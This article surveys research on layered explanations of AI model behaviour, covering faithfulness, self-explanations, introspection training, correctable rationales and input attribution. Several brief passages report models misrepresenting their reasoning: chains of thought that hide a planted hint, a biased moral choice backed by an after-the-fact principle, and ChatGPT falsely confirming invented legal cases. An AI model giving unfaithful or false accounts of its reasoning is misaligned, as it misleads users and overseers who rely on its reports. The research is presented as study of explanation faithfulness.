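# Layered explanations of AI model behaviour, and whether users can act on them

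## What a layered explanation is and what counts as acting on it

A layered explanation explains one piece of an AI model's behaviour at two or more levels, from the response itself down to the computation that produced it. The idea comes from explainable AI and interpretability, two overlapping fields that study why machine learning systems produce the outputs they do. Researchers' methods include asking the model for its reasons, varying the input to see how the output changes, and examining the network's internal state. A layered explanation combines several of these methods for the same response. Whether combining them is worth the effort depends on who receives the explanation and what that person can do with it.

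The models discussed here are mostly large language models, the systems behind chatbots. A large language model takes text and computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The software first splits the text into tokens and replaces each one with a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a series of processing stages called network layers. Each network layer rewrites every token's list, mixing in numbers from the tokens before it, so the list for "bank" is different after "river" than after "loan". The list a network layer computes for a piece of input is called an activation. After the last network layer, the model turns the final activation into probabilities, and the software picks a token and adds it to the text. The cycle repeats until the answer ends.

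An activation is a list of thousands of numbers that a reader cannot interpret directly. Researchers have found that some recognisable concepts correspond to a direction, which is a fixed pattern of increases and decreases across the whole list. A direction or unit that tends to respond to one such concept is called a feature.

### Four levels, one response

An explanation can stop at any of four levels of depth. The verbal level is an account in words, generated by the model or another model, of why the model gave a response. The input level covers which words, sentences or passages of the input changed the response, and by how much. The representation level covers the concepts that the activations encode while the model produces the response. The mechanism level covers how those concepts lead, step by step, to the output.

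Suppose someone asks a chatbot how loan interest works and mentions in passing that they left school at fifteen. The chatbot replies that the bank adds a little extra each month, and leaves out the rate, the compounding and the total cost. Suppose also that it answers this way because the model has inferred that the user has little education.

| Level | Explanation of the oversimplified answer | What the user could do with it |
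|---|---|---|
| Verbal | "I kept it short so that it would be easy to follow." | Ask for a fuller answer |
| Input | Without the remark about leaving school, the rate and the compounding come back; other deletions change little | Drop or reword the remark |
| Representation | A feature for "user has little education" is strong from that remark onward | Object to the estimate, or lower the feature if the interface allows it |
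| Mechanism | The education feature strengthens features for simple vocabulary, which make technical terms less probable | Little directly; a developer could weaken the link |

The chatbot's own sentence is true but omits what the user would most want to know. The input level identifies the remark that triggered the behaviour but not what the model inferred from it, which could have been youth or low income.

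Research supports most of this story. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied LLaMa2Chat-13B, an older open chatbot model. They used conversations with role-played users to train linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a label from the model's activations. The best probes identified the user's education level with 96% accuracy on conversations outside the training set. The researchers then shifted the activations toward high or low education while the model answered 30 questions, and GPT-4 correctly identified which answer was which in every pair. Nineteen people then used a version of the chatbot with a dashboard that showed the model's running estimate of their age, gender, education and socioeconomic status and let them change it. One noticed that the answer became "much shorter" after changing the estimate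 of education or socioeconomic status.

Fuentes and Mueller (2026) provide newer evidence in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*. They took the average activations for sentences in which a user claims long experience, subtracted the average for sentences in which a user claims to be a beginner, and treated the difference as an expertise direction. Adding this direction to the activations as the model ran, a technique known as steering, raised the reading level of the answers in two open-weight models, and subtracting it lowered the reading level. In two of the three models they scored, users who mentioned a college degree also scored higher on this direction than users who said they had never attended college.

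Fuentes and Mueller also found that the expertise score shifted with the user's stated race or gender even where the reading level of the answers barely changed, so testing outputs alone would have missed the shift. Such a hidden difference might still matter in other tasks. When they steered Llama-3-8B downward along the same direction in a hiring task, the share of candidates it recommended fell from 95% to 41%. This deliberate steering shows that the direction can affect decisions, though the natural differences between groups may be too small to do the same. Neither pair of experiments traced the full path from the concept to the words, so the mechanism row of the table has the least evidence.

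### Convincing, faithful and useful for prediction

The plausibility of an explanation is easy to confuse with its faithfulness. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) defines plausibility as how logical and coherent an explanation seems to its audience, whether or not it is correct. Faithfulness is how well the explanation matches what the model did in producing the response. The explanation "I kept it short so that it would be easy to follow" scores well on plausibility but poorly on faithfulness.

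Checking faithfulness directly is hard because nobody has a trusted record of the true cause to compare against. Researchers therefore often test counterfactual simulatability, which is how well an explanation lets an observer predict what the model would do if the input changed. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. Google's open model Gemma-3-27B described a random-number function in a short piece of code as returning values from 2 to 9, when the true range was 2 to 11. The proposed explanation was that the parameter names "max" and "min" had caused the error. If so, renaming them "a" and "b" should remove it. The error appeared in 26 of 30 responses with the original names and in 1 of 30 with the new ones.

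Uplift is how much better a person or agent performs with an explanation or tool than without it. Karvonen and colleagues measure uplift against a predictor that sees only the transcript, and they found that three tools for reading activations gave no uplift. Without such a baseline, evaluators would credit an explanation for predictions that anyone could have made from the original answer.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, build the baseline into their definition. For them a faithful explanation is one that helps an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs, and they score it as

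(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without).

If an observer predicts 70% of answers correctly without the explanation and 79% with it, the score is 0.09 ÷ 0.30, or 30% of the possible improvement. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, the models' own explanations scored between 11% and 37%, raising the observers' accuracy by about 4 to 11 percentage points. The observers were five other language models, so the result may not hold for people. Between 5% and 15% of explanations misled all five observers. In one such case, GPT-5.2 chose to let four men die rather than swerve into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but it chose to swerve when the sexes were swapped.

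Prediction is still only an indirect test of faithfulness. Hong and Roth (2026) point out in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* that an explanation can improve prediction and still be an after-the-fact story. In the loan example, "the model simplifies for people who mention leaving school early" would help users predict the chatbot's behaviour very well even if the concept the model used internally were low income.

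After reading an explanation, a user may feel better informed, predict the model better, or give more useful feedback, and the model itself may improve. Each effect can happen without the others, but studies that measure one are often cited as evidence of another. Hong and Roth measured the first two. They asked 28 volunteers to guess how GPT-4 would answer yes-or-no follow-up questions, with and without its explanation of an earlier answer. With the explanation, confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, which could well be chance in a study this small. Some participants switched from a right guess to a wrong one because a detail in the explanation sounded persuasive.

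Feedback is better when it identifies the fault. A user who knows about the education estimate can report "it assumed I was uneducated", which is far more useful to a developer than a thumbs-down. But the model improves only if somebody uses the report to change it. People who corrected the estimate on Chen and colleagues' dashboard immediately got a different answer, but their corrections didn't change the model's weights, so the chatbot stayed the same for the next user.

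### Who acts, and how

The builder of a layered explanation has to decide early who will act on it. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, want the whole field to judge its work by whether people can act on it. They call interpretability work actionable if it produces insights about a model that guide actions toward goals outside interpretability. Insights include findings about how a model processes its input, explanations of internal mechanisms, and methods that clarify behaviour. Actions are decisions that people would not have made otherwise, so an engineer who was going to retrain the model anyway has not acted on the explanation.

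They grade actionability on two dimensions. Concreteness is how precisely the action is specified, from a vague remark that a finding could inform safety research to exact instructions. Validation is how much evidence there is that the action achieves something. For the loan chatbot, "developers should watch for assumptions about users" is low on both. "Lower the education feature by a set amount whenever the user asks a financial question" is concrete but untested. To validate it, someone would have to try it and show that it improves the answers, leaves the model's other abilities intact, and works better than a plain instruction in the prompt.

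Researchers studying automated decisions about people use "actionable" more narrowly. In *An Actionability Assessment Tool for Explainable AI*, Singh, Miller and colleagues (2024) call an explanation actionable if people can use it to identify actions that would change the decision. People use their seven-question tool to rate, for example, whether the information points to at least one feasible action and whether they can break that action into steps. In their studies, people rated explanations that recommended specific steps above those that only described a different outcome. The scenarios were hypothetical, so the tool measures whether people think they could act. The definition also doesn't cover a developer who repairs the model.

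Little interpretability research meets the standard that Orgad and colleagues set, and they blame incentives first. Journals and conferences accept papers on new methods without asking for an application, and reviewers may dismiss applications as mere engineering. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of the submitted papers were marked as insufficiently actionable by at least one reviewer. Orgad and colleagues also blame how the research is done. Many studies use small models and simplified tasks, and compare interpretability techniques only with each other, although one benchmark found that prompting and fine-tuning often steer a model better. Most techniques are also hard to deploy because they need expert users and direct access to a model's weights and activations. A user of a proprietary chatbot can therefore get explanations at the representation and mechanism levels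 only if the company supplies them.

The same paper distinguishes five audiences, each with its own actions and its own needs.

| Audience | Example of an action | What the audience needs |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers and researchers | Curate training data; remove or strengthen a behaviour | Analysis of individual data points; methods for changing behaviour |
| Deployment engineers | Debug failures in one application | Explanations of model errors |
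| Domain experts and practitioners | Check the reasoning; refine a workflow | Explanations in terms of their own field |
| End users | Trust or override an output; adjust behaviour | A broad rationale in human terms; controls for steering the model |
| Policymakers and auditors | Enforce compliance or transparency | Summaries of the whole system |

Some researchers object to the standard itself. David Bau, in a 2025 essay in defence of curiosity, argues that research driven by curiosity deserves support for its own sake because nobody yet knows which techniques will lead to useful action. Orgad and colleagues reply that they do not disagree, since they intend actionability as a measure for the field to track and don't expect every paper to meet it immediately. They add that trying out a finding in practice provides good evidence that it reflects the model's real behaviour rather than an artefact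 of the analysis.

One of their own examples supports Bau's case. A 2021 study described certain parts of language models as a kind of key-value memory. It recommended no particular action and would have scored poorly on a strict test of actionability at the time, yet it pointed later researchers toward methods for editing the knowledge stored in a model. Such a test seems safer for judging a finished explanation that is about to be shown to users, because the possibility that it will be useful one day is a weak defence at that stage.

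### What doctors and teachers wanted to do

Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026), in *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, interviewed nine doctors and five computer science teachers. The doctors imagined using an AI recommendation system to choose drug dosages, and the teachers imagined using one to place students in courses. Each participant looked at a mock-up of the screen and said what they would do and what they would want to know. The researchers drew 12 categories of information and 60 distinct actions from the transcripts.

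Seven of the twelve categories concern the people and institutions around the system, such as the qualifications of the experts involved, the experience of other users, where to get help, and the consequences for patients or students. Three cover how the system's makers built it: its specification, their assumptions about users, and the sources of the data. The other two concern the link between a person's data and the output, including what different data would have produced. Participants most often mentioned cross-references to sources they already trusted, such as practice guidelines and state teaching standards.

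Of the 60 actions, 13 are interactions with the system, 17 take place in the outside world, and 30 are what the researchers call mental-state actions, such as recognising an option or deciding how far to rely on the system. Mental-state actions made up about four-fifths of all mentions in the interviews, with 2,190, against 200 for interactions with the system and 270 for external actions. One doctor said, "I think I would trust the application more", and conceded that this was not an active verb.

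How much weight the large number deserves depends on what counts as an action. The catalogue includes having feelings about the system, so a user who only feels informed counts as having acted. Orgad and colleagues would require a decision that the user would not otherwise have made. Only some mental-state actions, such as choosing one option over another, meet that requirement. The figures also include what people said about a screen whose buttons did not work, and nobody observed a doctor changing a dose.

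Very few of the 60 actions need information from inside the model. Users can consult a colleague, contact support, correct a record, share a decision, print a report, lobby for regulation or give up on the system without it. Judging performance requires published metrics. Working out which data influenced an output, or what other data would have changed it, requires input-level evidence, which anyone who can rerun the system can gather. The clearest exceptions are understanding the model's algorithm, including its parameter weights, and modifying how it operates.

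None of the 12 categories mentions learned concepts or activations. This may reflect the vocabulary of doctors and teachers more than their needs, and the systems they imagined worked from named variables such as a glucose reading. With a chatbot, the wrong information may be an estimate of the user's education that nobody entered. Correcting wrong information is an ordinary action in the catalogue, but in that case it requires an explanation at the representation level.

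*Explainability in Context* (Bello, Bello and colleagues, 2025) proposes a three-tier framework for matching explanations to audiences. The algorithmic and domain-based tier keeps the explanation true to the model and serves mainly developers and researchers. In the human-centred tier, domain experts question and refine the explanation. The social tier puts it into plain language for end users and society at large. The paper also calls these tiers levels, but they sort explanations by audience, whereas the verbal, input, representation and mechanism levels sort them by depth within the model. A single finding about the input could appear in all three tiers in different wording.

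Bello and colleagues illustrate the framework with a refused loan. A standard attribution method assigns each factor a share of the decision: −0.35 for a credit score of 580, −0.25 for an income of $28,000, −0.15 for existing debt and +0.10 for length of employment. GPT-4 then turns the numbers into a conversation. When asked what a higher income would do, the system replies that about $50,000 might bring that factor's contribution close to zero, and only afterwards offers to run a simulation. The figure is plausible but untested, and a language model can introduce such claims when it translates an explanation for a lay audience. Bello and colleagues describe the framework as a conceptual foundation that still needs empirical validation.

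The framework also leaves the model's inner workings largely to specialists, and the dashboard study gives some reason to question that choice. Several participants were uncomfortable seeing the chatbot's estimates, but as a group they strongly wanted to see them, and five said unprompted that they preferred the dashboard's controls to writing a longer prompt. However, all 19 had at least a college degree, so Chen and colleagues did not test the dashboard on anyone a chatbot would correctly class as having little education.

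## Explaining a response in words

The easiest way to find out why a chatbot gave an answer is to ask it. Any user can do that without a dashboard or access to activations, and can then question the reply. Researchers disagree about how much the reply reveals about the computation behind the answer. Part of the disagreement is about how the chatbot produced the explanation.

### Three ways to get an explanation

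The user can ask for an explanation after the answer has appeared. Researchers call this a post-hoc explanation. An example is "I kept it short so that it would be easy to follow" in the loan example. The explanation cannot have influenced the answer, because the answer already existed.

A model can also write out its reasoning before it answers, which researchers call a chain of thought. Developers used to elicit one with a prompt such as "Let's think step by step", and many recent models produce one unprompted. A language model generates each token from all the text before it, so the reasoning can affect the answer. But that text also includes the original question, and the answer need not follow from the written steps. Researchers have tested this by adding a line such as "Hint: B" to a multiple-choice question. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and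 colleagues, 2026) recounts that models gave the hinted answer because of the hint but did not mention the hint in their reasoning.

Hong and Roth had language models predict another model's answers to follow-up questions, and found that reasoning written before a response helped no more than an explanation written afterwards. Post-hoc explanations raised a weaker judge model's accuracy by 31.5 percentage points on average, and chains of thought raised it by 30.2. For a stronger judge, the gains were 15.6 and 14.9 points.

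To link the explanation more firmly to the answer, a developer can have the model first read the input and write a rationale, which is a justification or outline of reasoning. The model then answers from the rationale, without seeing the input again.

### What a rationale-only answer guarantees

Malaviya, Lee and colleagues (2023) describe this design for reading comprehension in *What if you said that differently?*. Let X be the input (a passage and a question), R the rationale and Y the answer. The ordinary rules of probability give

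P(Y,R|X) = P(Y|R,X) P(R|X).

This holds for any model that writes a rationale and then an answer. The first factor still contains X, so the answer may depend on something in the passage that the rationale leaves out. If the model sees only the rationale when it answers, X drops out of that factor:

P(Y,R|X) = P(Y|R) P(R|X).

For simplicity, the formula counts the question as part of R, because the model needs to know what to answer.

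One example asks who revived the Phoenician god Eshmun, based on a passage about him. A good rationale quotes the sentence about "the grieving goddess" and adds that she is Astarte. If the rationale omits her name, the model cannot go back to the passage for it. If two different passages led to the same rationale, the model's probability of giving each possible answer would be the same in both cases. The passage can therefore affect the answer only through text that the user can read. This also helps with finding faults, because a wrong answer means either that the rationale lacked what the model needed or that the answering stage failed despite having it.

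However, P(R|X) is the output of a neural network, and the formula does not show why the network wrote that rationale. The model could settle on an answer for a reason it never writes down, then write a rationale that leads to that answer. For example, a candidate's name could affect which parts of a CV a hiring model quotes, even if every quotation is accurate. P(Y|R) is also the output of a network, which may ignore the rationale and answer a familiar question correctly using knowledge from its training. Nor does the formula ensure that the rationale is true to the passage, or that its wording carries no information a human reader would miss.

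Later work examined some of these gaps. *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling* (Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) trained a model so that information from the question could reach the answer only through a chain of thought of limited length. Accuracy rose from 19.6% to 57.1% on GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and from 36.1% to 79.9% on ARC-Challenge (science questions). On average, the model came within three or four points of a version without the restriction. Corrupting the reasoning lowered the probability of the answer more than it did in the unrestricted version, so the answers depended more on the text. Other models could also use the reasoning, which makes it less likely that it was written in a private code. These tests all concern the step from the rationale to the answer, so it remains open why the model wrote that particular rationale.

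The restriction can also lower accuracy when the model isn't trained for it. Malaviya and colleagues prompted GPT-3.5 with a few examples. On Quoref, a general reading test, it answered 70.3% of questions exactly right when given the passage directly. When given only a rationale, it scored between 54.3% and 68.6%, depending on which of five kinds of rationale it used. On PubMedQA, which uses medical abstracts, it scored 69.3% when answering directly and between 46.7% and 70.2% when answering from rationales alone.

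### The objection that the explanation is a separate output

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that the text a model produces when asked to explain its output is not an explanation. The model generates this text by predicting likely next tokens, just as it generated the output. A true account of the mechanism would refer to the training data, parameters or activations that produced the output. If the model cannot draw on that information while generating the text, the text cannot reflect it. Asking for the output and the explanation in one prompt may make the answer more coherent, but in Sarkar's view it does not ground the explanation any better. Sarkar calls such text an "exoplanation", because it stands outside the output it is about.

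Sarkar's example of the harm is the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had tried to check a case by asking ChatGPT whether it was real, and ChatGPT replied that it was and that it could be found in legal databases. This reply was a false confirmation more than a false account of reasons, but it had the effect Sarkar fears from explanations, because a second fluent output made the first look verified.

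Sarkar does not want to abolish these outputs. People mostly need help deciding whether a response is right and how to fix it, which rarely requires knowing how the model produced it. Someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula gains more from an explanation of what the formula does than from one of the network that wrote it. Sarkar therefore suggests that a chatbot should answer "explain yourself" with a disclaimer, then arguments for and against its response.

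The description of how software generates E is correct, but the conclusion holds only if its condition is true. Network layers carry numbers from earlier tokens into later ones, so the activations computed for the question are still available when a model explains its answer in the same conversation. The same weights produce both texts, so a model could in principle work out how it would respond to a changed question by running part of the same computation. Experiments are needed to determine whether models do either of these things.

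In one such experiment, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one written by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. If any plausible reason would serve, the swap should not make observers' predictions worse, but it did in all five families tested. For the GPT-5 models, the models' own explanations gave observers 35.9% of the possible improvement in prediction, and the substitutes gave 31.7%. The gap ranged from 1.7 points for Gemma 3 to 4.3 points for GPT-5. The Gemma 3 models write no hidden reasoning before they answer, so access to such reasoning cannot explain why their own explanations helped more.

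Those figures also partly support Sarkar. The substitutes provided 88% to 95% of the benefit, although the models that wrote them had no access to the computation they were explaining. Most of the predictive value apparently comes from stating a sensible reason for the answer, which another capable model can do without that access. The value also depends heavily on the subject. Across all the models, explanations produced on average 42.8% of the possible improvement on questions about diabetes, but only 6.0% on moral dilemmas.

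### Training models to describe their own computations

In a paper first posted in November 2025, Li and colleagues tested whether training could produce a larger advantage. They used standard interpretability experiments to gather facts about a target model, then fine-tuned other models, which they call explainers, to state those facts in words. Fine-tuning means continuing a model's training on a narrower set of examples. One explainer was a copy of the target and another came from a different model family. If a model has special access to its own workings, the copy should learn to describe the target better than the other explainer does.

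They used three kinds of question. For the first, they took features from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. They gave the explainer a feature in place of a word and trained it to describe the inputs that activate that feature. For the second, they replaced an activation inside the target with one from a different input, and the explainer had to predict whether the output would change and to what. For example, they ran the target on "Paris is the capital of" with an activation from "Rome is the capital of". For the third, they returned to the multiple-choice hints, and the explainer had to predict how the target's answer would change if the hint were removed.

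| Question | Target | Copy of the target | Different model | Target without training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which inputs activate this feature? | Llama-3.1-8B | 76.2 | 70.3 | 40.1 |
| What happens to the output after the activation swap? | Qwen3-8B | 64.0 | 54.1 | 5.0 |
| What happens to the answer without the hint? | Qwen3-8B | 83.4 | 58.1 | 8.9 |

The scores in the top row are a language model's ratings, out of 100, of similarity to a reference description. The other scores are percentages of predictions that were right in every detail. The gap between copy and outsider is widest, at 25 points, for the hint question, which is also the closest to what a user might ask. The low scores in the last column are just as important. Without training, Qwen3-8B predicted that its answer would change in only 8.6% of cases, although the researchers had arranged for it to change in about half.

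The copy of Llama-3.1-8B also needed little training data. With 1,024 features per network layer, 0.8% of the training set, it reached 71% to 89% of its final scores on the feature question. The copy of Qwen3-8B reached only 24% to 66% of its final scores, which were lower than Llama's.

The same experiments suggest that an explainer can have this advantage without being the same model as its target. Two close relatives of Llama-3.1-8B described its features as well as the copy did, scoring 77.0 and 77.1. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 63.9, but rose to 74.1 when the researchers first trained a translation between its activations and the target's. An explainer seems to do well when its activations resemble the target's. A developer could therefore use a sibling model to explain a chatbot without modifying it.

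Li and colleagues trained a copy of the target model to explain the original, which they kept frozen. The copy therefore learned to describe the model as it was before this training. Since training changes how a model behaves, the explanations may not accurately describe the trained copy itself.

In *Introspective Coupling* (June 2026), Guo, Ruis and colleagues investigated this problem by giving Qwen3-8B inputs with and without a cue and recording whether the cue changed its answer. They then trained the model to state how its answer would change if the cue were absent. Across three tasks, the cue was a hint in a multiple-choice question, an instruction that framed a Reddit story about a personal conflict, or a description of the user's role, such as a teacher or a novelist, in a request the model might refuse. They took all the training labels from the original model and never updated them.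 They also penalised the model for departing from its original answers.

The model's behaviour still drifted a little, so some labels no longer described it. Where the old label and the new behaviour disagreed, the model's explanation matched the new behaviour 79% of the time in the hint task, 82% in the Reddit task and 63% in the refusal task. Guo and colleagues call this tendency to describe the new behaviour rather than repeat the old labels introspective coupling. It disappeared when they removed the penalty and the behaviour drifted much further. Before any explanation training, the model got only 14% to 18% of these explanations right.

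They also looked for a causal link inside the network by swapping activations between pairs of inputs and measuring how each swap changed the answer and the explanation. The two effects correlated at 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty. This suggests that the model trained with the penalty reuses part of the computation behind the answer when it generates the explanation. Sarkar argued that this kind of link could not exist, but it appeared here, though only after special training.

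The coupling persisted in two harder tests. In the first, the researchers took all the labels from a Llama model, and these labels matched Qwen's own on only 53% of examples. Accuracy on the hint task fell from 88% to 69%, but the explanations still fitted Qwen's behaviour better than Llama's. In the second, they taught the model to answer nonsense questions in the same format, without training it to explain those answers. Its explanations were correct 90.5% of the time for the questions it had been trained to answer and 79.8% of the time for new nonsense questions. A developer might therefore be able to keep updating a chatbot without collecting new explanations after each change.

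The setting is narrow, though, because Guo and colleagues trained and tested each model on one type of cue and always used the same form of question. They chose the cue themselves, whereas a user who asks "why did you say that?" usually doesn't know which part of the conversation mattered. The method also needs behaviour that varies, because a model that refuses nearly every harmful request regardless of the user's role can score well by learning to reply "no change" every time. The researchers' account of when coupling appears is incomplete, since one of their learning-rate experiments contradicted it.

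These self-reports may not be introspection in a strong sense. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that a strongly introspective report must depend on internal states that nobody could infer from the input alone. It must also come from a representation about those states, much as a person can notice that they are guessing. They re-examined earlier experiments in which a model learned to predict labels derived from its own activations, and found that a simple classifier that saw only the words of the input often did as well or better. In one test, the classifier scored 50%, against 46% for Llama-3-70B. They also examined experiments in which models had seemed to detect when researchers tampered with their activations. Four open models often confused such tampering with a prompt that pushed them toward the same concept.

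Other researchers are more optimistic. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that leading models have privileged access to their own patterns of behaviour, but that this ability does not carry over easily between models or tasks. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the overall results mixed. For a user, an explanation's accuracy matters more than whether it comes from introspection in the strong sense. A model that predicts its own answers by rerunning the computation internally would fail the second condition, but its explanations would still be useful. It is hard to tell whether a particular explanation is accurate, and Li and colleagues recommend checking self-descriptions against more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

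### Rationales that people can correct

Readers may be unable to act on an explanation even when it is accurate. Malaviya and colleagues studied which explanation formats people can correct most effectively. They used GPT-3.5, which is several generations old, and newer models would make fewer of its mistakes, so the results are now of historical interest. But unlike the prediction studies, they followed each piece of feedback through to a new answer.

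The researchers chose 98 cases from Quoref and 111 from PubMedQA that GPT-3.5 had answered wrongly with all five formats. People recruited online then wrote feedback on every rationale, giving 490 statements for Quoref and 555 for PubMedQA. The PubMedQA participants all worked in healthcare. Each participant located the faulty step, named the type of error, described it and suggested a repair. GPT-3.5 used this feedback to rewrite the rationale and answered again from the new version. The researchers excluded cases in which the feedback gave the answer away.

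One Quoref question required the first name of a person whose son was a bachelor diplomat. The rationales identified only the son, Charles. A participant pointed out that the question was about the parent and suggested looking in the preceding sentences.

| Format | What the user reads | Feedback incorporated, Quoref | Correct afterwards, Quoref | Feedback incorporated, PubMedQA | Correct afterwards, PubMedQA |
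|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markup-and-mask | Quoted sentences, with notes on who "she" or "it" is | 50% | 29.7% | 71% | 15.0% |
| Annotated report | Short quotations, each followed by an inference | 52% | 38.3% | 63% | 20.4% |
| Procedural | A plan built from a fixed set of operations | 58% | 38.6% | 56% | 8.7% |
| Subquestions | Smaller questions with their answers | 49% | 36.5% | 59% | 14.3% |
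| Decision tree | Yes-or-no questions, including the branches not taken | 56% | 37.5% | 70% | 17.1% |

On Quoref, the format that only quotes the passage did worst, and the four that show some reasoning did about equally well. The percentages are consistent with roughly 60 cases per format after exclusions, so the two-point spread among those four is about one case. On PubMedQA, the annotated report came first, and the procedural format, which had narrowly led on Quoref, came last. Malaviya and colleagues think medical criticism is hard to break into fixed operations. For example, one participant objected that a study of vitamin D and joint lesions had no control group, which is easy to write in a free-text note but hard to express as "extract a sentence" or "locate an entity".

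Participants found markup-and-mask the easiest format to criticise, perhaps because missing information is easy to point out. But on Quoref, their feedback repaired this format least often. On PubMedQA, GPT-3.5 incorporated feedback on this format more often than on any other, but reached the right answer in only 15% of cases. Asking users which format was easiest to correct would therefore have been a poor way to choose one.

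Two features of the design limit what the study shows about real users. First, the researchers asked participants to steer the model toward a reference answer, so participants had the solution to guide their corrections. Someone who asks a chatbot a question usually doesn't know the answer and may not notice an error. The repair rates are therefore probably optimistic for GPT-3.5. Second, every participant gave feedback on a rationale rather than a bare answer, so the study compares explanation formats but does not show that giving an explanation works better than giving none. A participant who saw only "Charles" could perhaps have written "that is the son, find the parent" just as easily.

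In a second study, 40 people rated rationales for correct answers to Quoref questions, and 44 did the same for PubMedQA. Both groups gave the annotated report high ratings for understanding and trust, and they rated quotations and depth of reasoning as the most important qualities. Because all the answers were correct, the study didn't test whether any format helps people distrust a wrong one. This is a concern because people valued quotations, and GPT-3.5 sometimes invented quotations from the passage when it revised a rationale.

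### Confidence and prediction

The 28 volunteers in Hong and Roth's study became much more confident after reading GPT-4's explanations, but their predictions improved by an average of only two percentage points. This change varied somewhat between types of follow-up question.

| Follow-up question | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Adds context ("Given that this animal is a large wild tiger…") | 76% | 82% |
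| Replaces a key term ("a car" becomes "a sports car") | 76% | 80% |
| Overturns an assumption ("If there were no king of France but a president…") | 36% | 40% |
| Changes a quantity ("all birds" becomes "some birds") | 82% | 84% |
| Written freely by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Written freely by Llama-3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| Written freely by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |

Each row covers 100 questions, so the largest gain is six extra correct guesses and the total gain is 15 out of 700. Participants always guessed first without the explanation, so a second look at the same question could account for part of the gain and part of the rise in confidence.

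The participants' comments help explain the pattern. Participants did better when the explanation stated a criterion they could apply to the new question. One explanation mentioned a national programme that provides free or cheap school lunches to eligible pupils, and a participant used that to predict the answer about who is guaranteed lunch. Participants struggled when the follow-up changed a condition the explanation had not discussed. After reading that a dealer could buy a Boeing 737-800 "if all conditions align", a participant could not tell what GPT-4 would answer once the conditions changed. This is a reason for builders to prefer explanations that state a rule and its limits over ones that offer supporting facts.

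People also gained far less than language models. The judge models in the same study improved by about 15 to 30 points on average, though on a larger set of questions and explanations. On the questions that people answered, a judge model made the same prediction as the person only about 60% of the time. This makes it more doubtful that the results of Mayne and colleagues hold for people.

### Training explanations on people's decisions

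Developers commonly train chatbots on approval, by having people compare two outputs and making the preferred kind more likely. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, Shu, Guo and colleagues (October 2026) instead rewarded explanations for helping readers make correct decisions. In their main task, people read a short social media post and judged whether a human or an AI had written it. The explanation was a few hints beginning "Look for…", with no verdict.

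The researchers first showed 2,452 volunteers hints from three leading models and collected 21,263 decisions. Only 51.3% of the decisions were correct. Next they trained a small predictor to estimate, from a post and its hints, which way a reader would decide. They then used the predictor in place of human readers to train an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. For each post the model generated eight sets of hints, and training favoured those that gave a reader the highest predicted chance of being right.

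Shu and colleagues tested the hints on 1,277 new participants, who made 14,789 decisions. People who saw only the post were right 50.2% of the time, compared with 51.2% for those who also saw hints from the untrained model and 63.8% for those who saw hints from the model trained on people's decisions. The best alternative, which used the same method with decisions simulated by a language model, reached 55.2%. Shu and colleagues also trained a version on 18,891 human preferences. People preferred its hints to those of the leading models 62.2% of the time, but those who used them did little better than chance. Another version, trained to classify the posts itself, was 85.6% accurate, but people who used its hints were right only about 55% of the time.

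This may be because most methods drew attention to signs of human writing, such as informal or emotional language, even when an AI had written the post. For AI-written posts, fewer than 40% of the hints from the other methods pointed toward an AI author, compared with 81.4% after training on decisions. Approval provided almost no signal for correcting this bias. When people compared two hints for an AI-written post, one pointing to the right answer and one to the wrong answer, they preferred the first only 50.8% of the time. They preferred longer explanations more clearly, choosing the longer one 58.7% of the time when it had more than 50 extra words.

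Shu and colleagues repeated the work with speeches from the US Congress, asking readers to guess the speaker's party. Accuracy was 50.7% without hints, 51.2% with hints from a carefully prompted model and 61.7% with hints from one trained on decisions.

These are solid gains in a large experiment, though the comparison has some flaws. The website did not run all the conditions at the same time, and participants chose how many posts to judge. The predictor also overestimated how often readers of the final hints would be right (71.2%, against an actual 63.7%), so training partly exploited its errors. The hints describe the post rather than the model's computation. A set of hints that mentions only signs of AI writing works much like a verdict, and someone could use the same method to steer readers toward a wrong verdict.

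The method also needs thousands of decisions on questions with known right answers, such as authorship or party membership. But with a chatbot that explains loan interest, nobody can look up which users should have asked for a fuller answer.

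## Showing which parts of the input mattered

Finding out which parts of the input changed a response requires neither known right answers nor the model's own account of its reasons. It takes five steps:

1. Divide the input into units, such as sentences.
2. Make edited copies of the input, each with some units removed or replaced.
3. Run the model on every copy.
4. Turn each new response into a number, such as its similarity to the original response.
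5. Use these numbers to give each unit a share of the credit.

Researchers call the editing perturbation and the resulting scores attributions.

### Leave-one-out and Shapley scores

Let N be the set of all n units, and let v(S) be the number from step 4 when the model sees only the units in a set S. The simplest attribution is the leave-one-out score, which is the drop in v when one unit i goes missing:

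LOO(i) = v(N) − v(N without i).

The Shapley score comes from game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among the players. Imagine starting with no units and adding them one at a time. The Shapley score is the average amount by which v rises when unit i arrives, taken over every possible order:

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ].

The sum runs over every set S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of units in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the units in S come before i. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) uses this formula to score the documents that a search system retrieves for a language model.

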